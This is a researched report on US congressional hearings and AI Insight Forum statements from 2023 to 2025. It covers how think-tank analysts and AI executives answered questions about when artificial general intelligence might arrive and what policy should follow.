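# Think-tank testimony to the US Congress on when AGI will arrive, 2023 to 2025

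## Congressional hearings, their witnesses and the AGI dates executives gave

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Between 2023 and 2025, the heads of several AI companies predicted that AGI would arrive within years, and committees of the US Congress held many hearings on AI. Some of the witnesses worked for think tanks, research organisations that advise on policy. Members of Congress asked a few of these analysts how far off AGI was. Others raised the question themselves, and others discussed AI's dangers at length without giving any dates.

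The arrival date of AGI mattered to legislators because new regulatory agencies and chip factories take years to set up. Work on both would have to start at once if AGI was five years away, but Congress could watch for a while if it was fifty.

### How a hearing works

The chair of a committee or subcommittee calls a hearing, and the majority party's staff invite most of the witnesses. The rules of both chambers let the minority call witnesses too, and in practice the two sides tend to agree on the list. A panel is therefore not a random sample of expert opinion. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) is the official record of a subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023. In it, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, tells Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that he is there because he had drawn attention to the pitfalls of AI as well as its promise.

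Before a hearing, each witness submits written testimony, which the committee prints in an appendix. The witness then speaks for about five minutes at the hearing, and the two versions can differ a good deal. *AI Is a National Security Lifeline* (Kitchen, 2023) discusses European regulation and lethal autonomous weapons at length, but Klon Kitchen, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, mentioned neither in his five-minute speech to a House subcommittee. Anyone checking whether a witness dated AGI has to look at both versions, because a witness may include a careful qualification only in the written testimony, or give a blunt estimate only when a member asks for one.

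Members then take turns with questions. At Kitchen's hearing on 18 July 2023, the chairman, Representative Mike Gallagher, gave members five minutes each, with a second round if time allowed, and banned acronyms and jargon (House Armed Services Committee, *Man and Machine*, 2024). Blumenthal gave senators seven minutes. The clock runs during both questions and answers, which leaves little time for a considered forecast. Near the end of his turn, Senator Lindsey Graham gave Altman one minute to explain how AI would change warfare. Blumenthal's subcommittee also put its witnesses under oath, as is the Judiciary Committee's custom, while Gallagher's went straight from the members' opening remarks to the first witness.

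After a hearing, members can send "questions for the record", which witnesses answer in writing. Four senators sent Altman such questions. Nobody sent any to Kitchen's panel, but the printed volume includes written replies to questions that two members asked during the hearing. The volumes also contain documents that members inserted, which are not testimony. The May 2023 record includes a report of more than 1,200 pages by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an outside policy group. The House volume reprints an essay by the investor Marc Andreessen, who was not a witness.

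Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened the AI Insight Forums in late 2023. Unlike the hearings, they were held behind closed doors. The public has the participants' written statements but no transcript of senators questioning them.

### Who a think-tank witness speaks for

Five think tanks need introducing:

- RAND is a large nonprofit research organisation that grew out of work for the US Air Force after the Second World War and still does much of its research for the federal government.
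- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research centre that Georgetown University opened in 2019.
- The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank specialising in defence and foreign policy.
- The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also in Washington, is older and covers international security more broadly.
- The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) is a free-market think tank on the right of American politics that describes itself as nonpartisan.

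AEI printed a notice on the cover of Kitchen's statement that the institute takes no institutional positions and that the views are the author's own. RAND attaches a similar notice to its analysts' testimony. Think tanks employ scholars who disagree with one another, and most leave each scholar responsible for their own conclusions. It can therefore be accurate to write that RAND's president told the Senate something but wrong to write that RAND believes it.

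Company witnesses usually speak for their employers. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, told senators in May 2023 what IBM wanted Congress to do, and Altman mostly said "we". But Haniyeh Mahmoudian, who worked for the AI company DataRobot and sat on a federal AI advisory committee, told Gallagher's subcommittee that she was testifying in her individual capacity.

Some witnesses also hold more than one post. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To receive testimony on the state of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2023) lists Jason Matheny both as RAND's president and as a commissioner of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up by Congress. The House record lists Kitchen as a nonresident fellow, a title that think tanks generally give to people whose main job is elsewhere. People also dispute how much the ties between think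 tanks, their funders and the AI companies matter.

### What witnesses meant by AGI

The working definition above, human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, is looser than some that Congress heard. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified on 25 July 2023 that AGI means machines that match or exceed human capabilities "in every relevant dimension". OpenAI's charter, the statement of principles that Altman cited to senators, describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system that beat people at most paid jobs but did much worse than them at a few things would meet OpenAI's definition but not Russell's. Two people could therefore agree about what a system can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

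Members and witnesses also used different terms for related ideas. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who testified alongside Russell, referred to "human-level intelligence". At the same hearing, Blumenthal referred to "superhuman AI", which is closer to what the field calls superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. A predicted date for one does not necessarily apply to the other, and the executives' predictions are hard to compare for the same reason.

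### The dates executives gave, and did not give

Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, all figured in the hearings of mid-2023. Only Musk was linked to a specific AGI timeline, and he was not a witness. According to Fox News' *House committee experts bash Elon Musk's predictions for AI*, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on Gallagher's subcommittee, told Kitchen's panel that Musk had put AGI "five to six years away" in a conversation with Gallagher. Gallagher said in his opening remarks that he had had a discussion with Musk the previous week, so the prediction points to 2028 or 2029. Khanna said the timeline surprised him and asked the witnesses for theirs, which were longer. His one-line account of Musk's view included no definition of AGI and no indication of how confident Musk was.

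Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the Senate no date for AGI in May 2023. He proposed a federal agency to license powerful AI systems, and Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that anyone could license so vast a technology. Altman replied that the licences were meant for the approach to AGI, not for the models of the day. On when AGI would arrive, he said "this may take a long time. I'm not sure." Towards the end of the hearing, though, he said more capable systems were "maybe not super far" off. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) described AGI as technology that OpenAI exists to make safe and beneficial, and said the company's nonprofit arm would control it.

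Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, gave the only estimate of when AGI would arrive that anyone spoke aloud that day. He told senators that AGI was not close, despite the media hype, and tentatively suggested fifty years ("maybe let's say it's 50 years"). Asked later about AI that improves itself, he thought a big advance could take two years or twenty.

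In July, Amodei gave a more specific timeline, but for the use of AI to make biological weapons rather than AGI. He sorted AI risks into short-, medium- and long-term, and spent his opening statement on this medium-term one. In a six-month study, Anthropic and biosecurity experts had found that existing models could supply some of the hard-to-find steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces. He later told senators to aim their safeguards at 2025 and 2026, with some chance that 2024 would already matter.

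He gave no such number for AI that acts on its own, the nearest thing to AGI in this part of his testimony. He said the risks from "truly autonomous" models were more than two or three years away, though perhaps not by much, and elsewhere put them "some unspecified period" after the biological ones. He still argued that the United States had to speed up the move of advanced chip production to its own soil, because the move looked likely to take five to seven years, longer than the two or three he gave for the most frightening uses.

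Blumenthal combined these estimates into one. In the record of the July hearing, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) also covers, he says that superhuman AI is perhaps "a couple of years away" and that all three witnesses agree it is not decades away. No witness had offered that date, and the three had not agreed to rule out decades. Amodei responded by separating the biological risks from the autonomous ones. Bengio said it could be a few years but also a couple of decades, because nobody can predict research. He had said in his opening statement that he and other leading researchers once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now expected it sooner. Russell told the subcommittee that many researchers saw AGI on the horizon, but he gave no year.

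In 2024 and 2025 company leaders gave more definite dates, mostly outside Congress. In an April 2024 interview Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. That was about three years earlier than the date Khanna had relayed nine months before, even though the standard Musk described sounds more demanding. In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", though it could take longer. Two to three thousand days from then would be between early 2030 and late 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood the term, but that statement did not include a year.

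Amodei avoided the term "AGI". His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* discusses "powerful AI", which he defines partly as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, so quoting him as "Amodei says 2026" leaves out most of his range. Anthropic was firmer in March 2025, when it told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave the longest timeline of the group, saying in spring 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away.

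These dates range from Musk's 2025 to 2035, the end of Hassabis's range. A witness who told Congress that "the companies" expected AGI by a certain year was therefore choosing one of several conflicting dates.

### Four positions, and the hearings

Think-tank witnesses took one of four positions on AGI timelines. Some warned about AI or recommended laws without estimating when AGI would come. Others told members that the executives' timelines were too short or that the whole subject was a distraction. A third group urged preparation even though the date was unknown, arguing that AGI could arrive early and that government needed a head start. A fourth group accepted near dates, either giving short estimates of their own or basing policy on AGI arriving within a few years.

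Among the 2023 witnesses from outside the think tanks, Altman gave no date for AGI, and Marcus doubted the predicted dates. Bengio's estimate ranged from a few years to decades. He urged preparation despite this uncertainty because the short end of the range, "say, 5 years", worried him.

A witness who reports someone else's AGI date does not necessarily accept it. An analyst who tells senators that OpenAI's staff expect AGI in three years may privately think the staff are wrong. Silence is also weak evidence, because a witness who gave no date may have had no view, or may have had one that nobody asked for. The four labels therefore describe what a person said at a particular hearing, and the same person could receive a different label a year later.

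The table lists five hearings from the first months in which these questions reached Congress.

| Date | Committee | Think-tank witness | Did anyone date AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2023 | Senate Armed Services, Subcommittee on Cybersecurity | Jason Matheny, RAND | See the next section |
| 16 May 2023 | Senate Judiciary, Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law | None (Altman, Marcus and Montgomery testified) | Altman did not; Marcus floated 50 years |
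| 22 June 2023 | House Science, Space, and Technology | Jason Matheny, RAND; Dewey Murdick, CSET | See the next section |
| 18 July 2023 | House Armed Services, Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation | Klon Kitchen, AEI | Khanna relayed Musk's five to six years; Kitchen thought it too short |
| 25 July 2023 | Senate Judiciary, Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law | None (Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified) | Amodei did not; Bengio said a few years to decades |

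*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) dates the House Science hearing to 22 July, but this must be a mistake for 22 June, because the page went up on 25 June.

Three of the five hearings are in the table because a think-tank analyst testified, and the two Judiciary hearings because a leading AI company's chief executive did. The hearings were selected for relevance, and the list is far from complete. It omits another Senate hearing held the day Altman testified, on the government's own use of AI, and the hearings of 2024 and 2025, which are discussed with their witnesses. The selection also favours hearings where somebody brought up AGI, so the number of witnesses holding each position is weak evidence of how common that position was among think-tank analysts generally.

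## Witnesses who warned about AI but gave no AGI date

Jason Matheny, RAND's president, testified about AI to three congressional committees between March and June 2023 and warned each of them that it could be used dangerously. When a senator asked him how close AGI was, he said he did not know. In September 2023, three think-tank analysts appeared before a Senate subcommittee. A senator asked how much time there was to put safeguards in place, but none of the analysts gave a date for AGI.

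### Jason Matheny's three hearings

Senator Gary Peters, chairman of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, asked Matheny about AGI at the end of a hearing on 8 March. According to the committee's official record, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he asked all three witnesses what risks AGI posed and how likely it realistically was in the near future. He said Congress had usually waited to see a technology's harms before regulating it, and he feared that AI was moving too fast for that.

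Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said she never wanted to make a prediction on a congressional panel and left the question of likelihood to her more technical colleagues. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said AGI did not keep him up at night. He expected it to cause the same harms as existing systems, only "supercharged", and he worried more about people going to jail because of a software error.

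Matheny, who spoke last, said "I do not know" and called it a really hard question. He then named some steps he thought important whether AGI was nearer or farther than people thought. He wanted regulation that included outside tests or audits, and he wanted policymakers to learn more about the subject. He also wanted the government to know where large amounts of computing power were going and to keep them away from countries without democratic standards. His answer is close to the third position, preparing while the date is unknown, which Jim Mitre of RAND argued at greater length in 2025. But it was a short answer to one question, and Matheny's prepared remarks from the year he gave it dealt with particular dangers and did not rely on AGI.

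The boldest claim about human-level AI that day came from the psychologist Jordan Peterson, who was not a witness. Senator Ron Johnson, the acting senior Republican, had wanted him to testify by video, but Peters had insisted that witnesses appear in person. Johnson read out parts of Peterson's statement and announced that Republicans would not attend. Peterson had written that AI as intelligent as people was already "a current actuality", citing as part of his evidence ChatGPT's score of 1020 on the SAT, the American college entrance test, which he equated with an IQ of about 110. A test score is weak evidence of general ability, and none of the three witnesses discussed the claim.

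Matheny's own warnings were about misuse. He told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the country was unprepared for AI that helped people create new cyber weapons, run large disinformation campaigns or design advanced biological weapons. He noted that language models write computer code as well as English, and said that if the trend continued, much less skilled people might be able to carry out cyberattacks that only governments could manage at the time. He cited AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an early sign that AI could speed up other sciences. It could also help someone design a pathogen worse than any in nature. He was especially worried about states using AI to target particular ethnic groups, and said China had shown an interest in such weapons, but gave no details.

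He gave no dates for any of these dangers. The only future year in his opening statement was 2030, by which China aims to become the world's main centre of AI innovation. That target is not a forecast of what AI will be able to do by then.

AGI did not come up on 19 April, when Matheny testified to a subcommittee on cybersecurity. The word index at the end of the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript has no entry for AGI or superintelligence. It lists "general" three times, each time as General Joseph Dunford's rank.

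Senator Mike Rounds, a pilot, came closest to the subject. He suggested that AI would differ from an autopilot because it would do everything a human pilot does and also decide where to go, and he asked the witnesses to criticise the comparison. Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir thought Rounds was right in the long run, but said that AI systems were tools for now and that turning them into agents would take a lot of hard work. Matheny called them co-pilots in training, which would need a licensing system before anyone could trust them to fly. Neither witness said when AI might be ready to act as Rounds described.

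Rounds also asked about a pause. A few weeks earlier, a group of AI researchers and industry figures had published a letter in which they urged labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Matheny thought it would be "close to impossible" to reach a verifiable international agreement, and he was not sure that democracies would use the time well. He thought the best argument for a pause was that American labs needed to improve their security before rivals stole their models. The value of a pause also depends on how soon dangerous systems would arrive without one, which nobody at the hearing discussed.

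Much of what Matheny proposed depended on the size of AI systems, which officials can measure. Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, his written statement for the April hearing, suggested making companies report three things:

- computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips
- training runs of more than 10²⁷ bit operations
- models with more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training

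He left these figures out of his speech. By June his threshold for training runs was 10²⁶ operations, which is probably about the same as the earlier 10²⁷. The earlier figure seems to follow US export rules for chips, which multiply the number of operations by the length in bits of the numbers involved. With 16-bit numbers, 10²⁷ bit operations are about 6 × 10²⁵ ordinary operations.

The House Science Committee held the June hearing on the 22nd, and Dewey Murdick, CSET's executive director, was also on the panel. According to the committee's transcript, neither man mentioned AGI in his opening statement or in his answers to the first nine members who asked questions. Matheny warned that the United States could lose its lead if there were a serious AI accident, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. He wanted red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do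 harm, before anyone published the largest models, because nobody could take them back afterwards. He also listed ambitious research projects for the government to fund, including one on how to design AI agents that would keep to a set of values in every situation. That problem matters more as AI grows more capable and independent, but he did not say when it would need to be solved.

Murdick came closer to a forecast when he said that teams of people and machines would be central to AI's development over the next decade. He worried that people would trust their AI partners when they should not, or ignore them when they should listen. This suggests that he expected AI to keep working alongside people into the early 2030s. However, he did not predict that AGI would take longer than that, and the members who questioned him did not ask whether it would.

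### Three think-tank analysts on 19 September 2023

The September hearing is the best test of what think-tank analysts would say about timing, because all three witnesses were think-tank analysts. Senator Maggie Hassan chaired it, and Senator Mitt Romney was the senior Republican. In the official record, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), Romney says senators had been getting briefings from "various luminaries" of the technology world. He expected more from these witnesses because he thought they were closer to the details.

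Gregory Allen ran the AI centre at CSIS and had worked on AI policy at the Defense Department. His opening statement was about technologies that had become cheap enough for small groups to use. In 2016 the Islamic State flew more than 300 drone missions in one month of the battle for Mosul, using drones that typically cost $650. The American biological weapons programme of the Second World War needed about 4,000 people, whereas by 2023 even amateurs could edit the genes of a virus. His third example was forged video and audio. He did not need to forecast anything, because all his examples had already happened or were happening at the time.

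Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, came closer to discussing AGI. He warned that without effective safeguards, broadly capable AI could speed the spread of several threats. His list of threats included "progressively more general intelligence", between nuclear weapons and "other threats not yet conceived". He did not explain what he meant by more general intelligence, and no senator asked him to.

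Murdick was the only one to discuss superintelligence as a separate topic. He described it as AI that could act with some independence in the digital and physical worlds. He said such systems did not exist and "we do not really know how to build them". He still wanted research and monitoring so that the government would notice any development that should change its plans.

The three also differed on how fast AI was advancing. In his written statement, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) said that the drivers of progress (better algorithms and hardware, a more capable workforce and more investment) were growing exponentially. At the hearing he said only that they "continue to advance", which is a much weaker claim.

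In his spoken closing remarks, Allen distinguished AI built for one task, such as spotting military vehicles in satellite images, from newer, "increasingly general" systems such as ChatGPT, which he said were improving exponentially. He said AI would be 1,000 times better in 20 years if it followed Moore's Law, the observation that computers double in speed about every two years for the same price. Over the previous decade, he added, AI had improved much faster than that. His arithmetic is right, since ten doublings make 1,024. But Moore's Law is about computing power, and there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system is 1,000 times "better".

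Neither Allen nor Alstott estimated how far the systems of 2023 were from human-level ability. Without that estimate, the senators could not have worked out a date for AGI, even from a reliable growth rate. Allen concluded that Congress should design rules for systems far more capable than the current ones, and that a new federal agency was worth considering.

Murdick gave no growth rate. He told Hassan that the future was hard to forecast, and that most of the systems he foresaw would work with people and respond to their prompts, without the independence that AI has in films.

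Romney then asked how the country could get from having no safeguards to having the ones the witnesses recommended, who should be in charge, and how much time there was. Allen compared AI with electricity, which constantly caused fires and deaths until companies and government agencies made it safe. He added that the government was badly short of AI experts. Alstott said that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, but that none had clear responsibility for stopping an AI likely to get millions of people killed. Neither said how much time there was. At the end, Allen apologised for leaving some of Romney's questions unanswered and returned to several of them, but not to the one about time.

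Murdick did answer it. He said that in some cases there was no time at all, because every day without a system for reporting AI's harms meant losing information about them. For something like Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, he said "I think we got some time there", though the work should start long before it arrived. This was the closest anyone on the panel came to an AGI timeline, but he didn't say how many years "some time" meant.

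The witnesses disagreed most sharply about biological weapons. Alstott said in the record of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that existing AI could already help terrorists conceive, design and carry out an attack that would cause a pandemic. Murdick thought dangerous information was already so easy to find that chatbots would make less difference than people feared, and that other measures, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, probably deserved higher priority. Alstott also wanted those orders checked.

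Alstott was more cautious when Hassan asked him about the risk. He said RAND was still working out how large the risk was and was running an experiment to compare teams planning an attack with and without AI. RAND published the results in January 2024. Plans made with a language model were not significantly more viable than plans made with the internet alone. The results do not show what later models can do, but they gave legislators a check on one of the hearing's most alarming claims within four months.

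The witnesses at these hearings were less independent of one another than their job titles suggest, so when RAND and CSET witnesses took a similar approach, senators were partly hearing from one circle of colleagues. Matheny was the founding director of CSET, which Murdick later ran. Matheny, Murdick and Alstott had all worked at the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Alstott said his testimony built on Matheny's earlier testimony to Congress.

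No one from CNAS was on these four panels, so the hearings don't show what its analysts thought about when AGI would arrive, or whether CNAS witnesses discussed the subject at other hearings between 2023 and 2025.

### Making policy without a forecast

The best argument for leaving out a date is that many sensible rules do not need one. Alstott proposed that companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, several times more than anyone had used before, should have to protect it from theft and let independent assessors check it for threats to national security before, during and after training, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. The government could hold back a model that failed. Such a rule would take effect whenever a company built a big enough system, whether in 2024 or 2040, so senators could vote for it whether they think AGI is a fantasy or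 expect it within five years.

The dangers these witnesses described could also arrive well before AGI. A model could help someone make a virus without matching people at most other tasks. If Congress had organised its work around the arrival of AGI, it might have prepared for these dangers too late.

Murdick cited quantum computing as a precedent. Quantum computers may one day break the encryption that protects government secrets. Nobody knows when or whether this will happen, but he wanted agencies to start replacing their encryption immediately because the work would take years. Starting without a date makes sense when preparation is slow and fairly cheap and being late would be very damaging.

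This approach still requires some forecasting. The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same ability from less computing, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below a fixed threshold. Alstott listed better algorithms first among the drivers of progress. Officials would have to keep revising the threshold, and they would need some idea of how fast AI was advancing to decide how often. The figures varied even within RAND. Matheny's threshold for reporting a computing cluster in April was 1,000 chips, and Alstott's in September was 10,000.

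A list of measures that are useful under any timeline does not tell Congress which to do first or how much to spend. Matheny wanted research into controls built into AI chips that would stop anyone from training large models without safeguards. That research could be an excellent investment if AGI is twenty years away, but may come too late if it is three. Murdick made a similar point in his opening statement to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, saying that to set priorities, legislators needed to know who might pose a threat, how severe it would be, and "how much time we have to plan". He did not estimate how much time there was to plan for superintelligence.

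The other consequence is that nobody examined the executives' predictions. Representative Khanna had relayed Musk's prediction to a House subcommittee two months before the September hearing. Senators were getting their own briefings from technology leaders, and Romney had said he hoped to learn more from these three analysts. Two of them were unusually well qualified to judge such a prediction. Alstott's work at IARPA had included forecasting in science and technology, and Murdick had set up an office there to anticipate future developments. No senator asked either of them whether Musk's date, or any other executive's, was believable, and neither raised the question.

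## Witnesses who doubted the executives' dates

Klon Kitchen of AEI, in July 2023, and Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, in September 2025, told House subcommittees that AGI would arrive later than the dates members put to them. Neither said how much later. A third think-tank analyst, Hodan Omaar, told senators in December 2023 that the most alarming talk about AGI was misleading, but she did not dispute anyone's date.

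The sceptics made three claims, sometimes in the same answer. They said that AGI would arrive later than predicted, that the term was too vague for anyone to predict a date, and that talking about AGI distracted people from the AI they already had. The first two claims are hard to reconcile, because it is hard to judge whether AGI will arrive late without a clear definition of it.

### Klon Kitchen's answer to Ro Khanna

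At a hearing on 18 July 2023, Khanna asked about Musk's prediction that AGI was five or six years away. Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and the Defense Department, answered first. He called AGI "an ill-defined concept". When Gallagher told him to define it, Wang said it meant AI that was generally intelligent in the way humans are, and pointed out that current systems struggled even with basic maths. He thought AGI should not affect how the country planned for economic or military leadership, and that predicting its arrival was often a way to distract from the current conversation. According to the House Armed Services Committee's published transcript, he never said whether Musk's estimate was too short.

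Kitchen said Wang was "exactly right". He expected foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, to become more capable and more widely useful, and noted that they sometimes had abilities nobody had trained them for. But he called AGI within five years "aspirational", as did Haniyeh Mahmoudian of DataRobot. She thought AI was heading toward AGI, though "obviously" not in five years, and wanted spending on safety to accompany spending on research.

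None of the three offered another date, and Khanna did not press them for one. Kitchen gave no reason for his doubt. The unexpected abilities he mentioned are, if anything, a reason to think AGI could arrive sooner than people expect.

Earlier in the hearing he had used "aspirational" for the hope that AI would generate useful training data for other AI systems, which he said he suspected was not possible yet. When Representative Elissa Slotkin asked for the worst case over the next decade, he talked about an enemy with better logistics and supply chains, which suggests that he pictured AI helping armies rather than replacing people.

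Kitchen's written statement does not mention AGI. Its closest thing to a timeline is a quotation from the consultancy McKinsey, which estimated that machines could take over half of today's work activities between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. Kitchen was illustrating AI's economic promise, and automating half of work activities falls well short of AGI, so 2045 is not his date for AGI.

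Kitchen and Mahmoudian thought AGI would take longer than Musk had predicted. Fox News reported that all three witnesses thought so, but Wang did not. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk says ‘digital superintelligence’ could exist in 5–6 years*, Musk had told Gallagher and Khanna that he would be surprised not to see "digital superintelligence" in roughly that time. At the hearing, Khanna restated this as AGI, which by most definitions is a lower bar. Anyone who rules out AGI by a certain year also rules out superintelligence by then, so Kitchen's answer also applies to Musk's original prediction. But a witness who thought AGI was possible in six years and superintelligence was not would have had no reason to mention the difference.

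### Hodan Omaar's statement to the AI Insight Forum

Omaar was a senior policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. She took part in the eighth of Senator Chuck Schumer's AI Insight Forums, on 6 December 2023. This was a closed forum, not a committee hearing, although the cover of her submitted statement has the words "Hearing on". His office's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan among the other participants.

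The forum's subject was risk, alignment and "doomsday scenarios". Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, started from the phrase "God-like AI", which the investor Ian Hogarth had used that April for a superintelligent computer that develops on its own and can transform the world. She listed three ways in which it could hypothetically wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects:

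- Accidents, in which developers unwittingly build a system that does not share human values. It might launch weapons, or refuse to launch them.
- Misuse by a rogue state or a terrorist group, for example to get instructions for designing a pathogen.
- Structural disruption, in which AI upsets the balance between countries. If AI could assess a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, mutual deterrence might break down and nuclear war would become more likely.

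She objected less to these scenarios than to the religious language around them. Critics had accused genetic engineers of "playing God" too, she said, and the phrase made scientists look arrogant without establishing any facts. Her main example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people had feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and she thought halting physics research because of such fears would have been misguided.

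The comparison is weaker than it looks. Physicists thought the collider was safe because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. No similar natural experiment exists for machines more intelligent than people. A dangerous black hole would also have been an unwanted by-product, whereas several companies are building AGI on purpose.

Malo Bourgon argued the opposite at the same forum. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of advanced AI. Bourgon (2023) said in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that upcoming general AI systems were different and that the approach of the last fifty years would not work for them.

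Omaar's recommendations do not depend on the collider comparison, though. She said the collider's safe record was no reason to ignore potential risks. Because experts disagreed about AGI and policymakers could not tell which of them were right, she argued, the government had to deal with the possibility. She wanted to begin by finding out which dangers were plausible.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had proposed an international panel on AI safety, modelled on the one that assesses climate science. Omaar feared that the panel would reach a brittle consensus because the field was so young, and that its findings might become politicised. She suggested a Search for Artificial General Intelligence Institute, modelled on the SETI Institute, which looks for signs of extraterrestrial life. Its staff would agree on a definition of AGI, design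 tests for it and decide in advance whom to notify if a system passed. Companies could take part voluntarily, and whistleblowers could send in information.

She gave no date and said that the institute did not presuppose that AGI was imminent. She therefore doubted the rhetoric rather than the timeline, and her proposal would also suit someone who wanted to prepare without knowing the date. The proposal's main weakness is that it would give warning only after somebody had built AGI. A company that was far ahead might also prefer not to volunteer.

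### Nicol Turner Lee and Adam Thierer in 2025

Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center for Technology Innovation at Brookings, a Washington think tank, testified to a House Oversight subcommittee on 17 September 2025 as the Democrats' witness. In *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2025), she noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had said AGI would come within a few years. "Many external researchers", she wrote, were far more sceptical. She cited a survey of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which more than three quarters of respondents did not believe that current methods were likely to lead to AGI.

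In her written testimony she attributed the doubt to other people, but at the hearing she stated it as her own view. According to the official record, the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), she said that "people like me are far more skeptical of AGI" because not enough was known. Not knowing enough is a good reason to be unsure of a near date, but not a reason to believe a distant one.

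Representative John McGuire then asked Turner Lee to predict a date. He told her that Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation who was also on the panel, expected the "singularity" in 2026. Hammond had described this as the point at which AI systems can build their own successors. Turner Lee answered that it would take longer, because the idea was still "a little bit more hypothetical". Kinsey Fabrizio of the Consumer Technology Association, an industry body, agreed with her.

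McGuire had misreported Hammond, however. The subcommittee's chairwoman, Nancy Mace, had attributed the 2026 date to Musk, and Hammond had called it "pretty aggressive" and leaned towards 2029. Turner Lee was therefore rejecting a date that Hammond, the most bullish witness on the panel, also thought was early. It is unclear whether she also thought 2029 was too early. McGuire had asked for quick answers, and he moved on to China.

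Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified to House panels at least four times in 2025. He opposes strict regulation of AI, but his written statements give no evidence that he doubts the executives' dates. In *Adam Thierer Testimony*, his statement of 21 May, he asked Congress for a moratorium on state AI rules. *Adam Thierer Congressional Testimony* (2025), his statement of 5 June, is about the government's own use of AI. Neither mentions AGI. In his September statement, *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025), he asked Congress to override state rules on the most advanced models and leave their safety to federal bodies.

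Two small signs suggest that Thierer takes rapid progress seriously, though neither amounts to a view on AGI. A footnote to his May statement cites two papers on whether advanced AI could cause explosive economic growth. At a hearing on 8 April about the Chinese company DeepSeek, Thierer (2025) admitted that he was "stunned" by how fast China had caught up in AI.

Thierer did not discuss AGI, but the moratorium he supported would have lasted ten years, until 2035, which is later than every date the executives had given. If the executives were right, AGI would have arrived while states were still unable to enforce most rules written specifically for AI. Thierer responded to worries about unprotected consumers by saying that existing laws already covered many harms and that Congress could still add national rules.

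### Whether AGI is further off than the executives said

AI researchers have been wrong about this before, which is the best argument for doubting the dates, though Kitchen and Turner Lee did not make it. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. Executives also have an incentive to predict early success, because it helps them raise money. Hammond told the September 2025 hearing that the companies' leaders were "deadly serious" and that this was not marketing. He may well be right, but Simon was also serious when he made his prediction, and it was wrong.

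Wang's remark about basic maths was the only technical evidence Khanna received. It showed that the systems of 2023 were not AGI, which nobody disputed, but estimating when AGI will arrive also requires knowing how quickly the flaws are disappearing. This flaw was disappearing fast, and in September 2025 Hammond told the subcommittee that language models reasoned through PhD-level maths problems.

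Hammond also cited data on the rate of progress from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long a person would need to do them. That length had doubled every four to seven months for six years. GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest model, had reached two hours and 17 minutes, so two more doublings would take the length past a full working day. The trend could stop, and human ability includes much more than long software tasks. Hammond himself expected AI's abilities to stay uneven for several more years. But a sceptic who accepts the measurements has to explain why progress would slow down.

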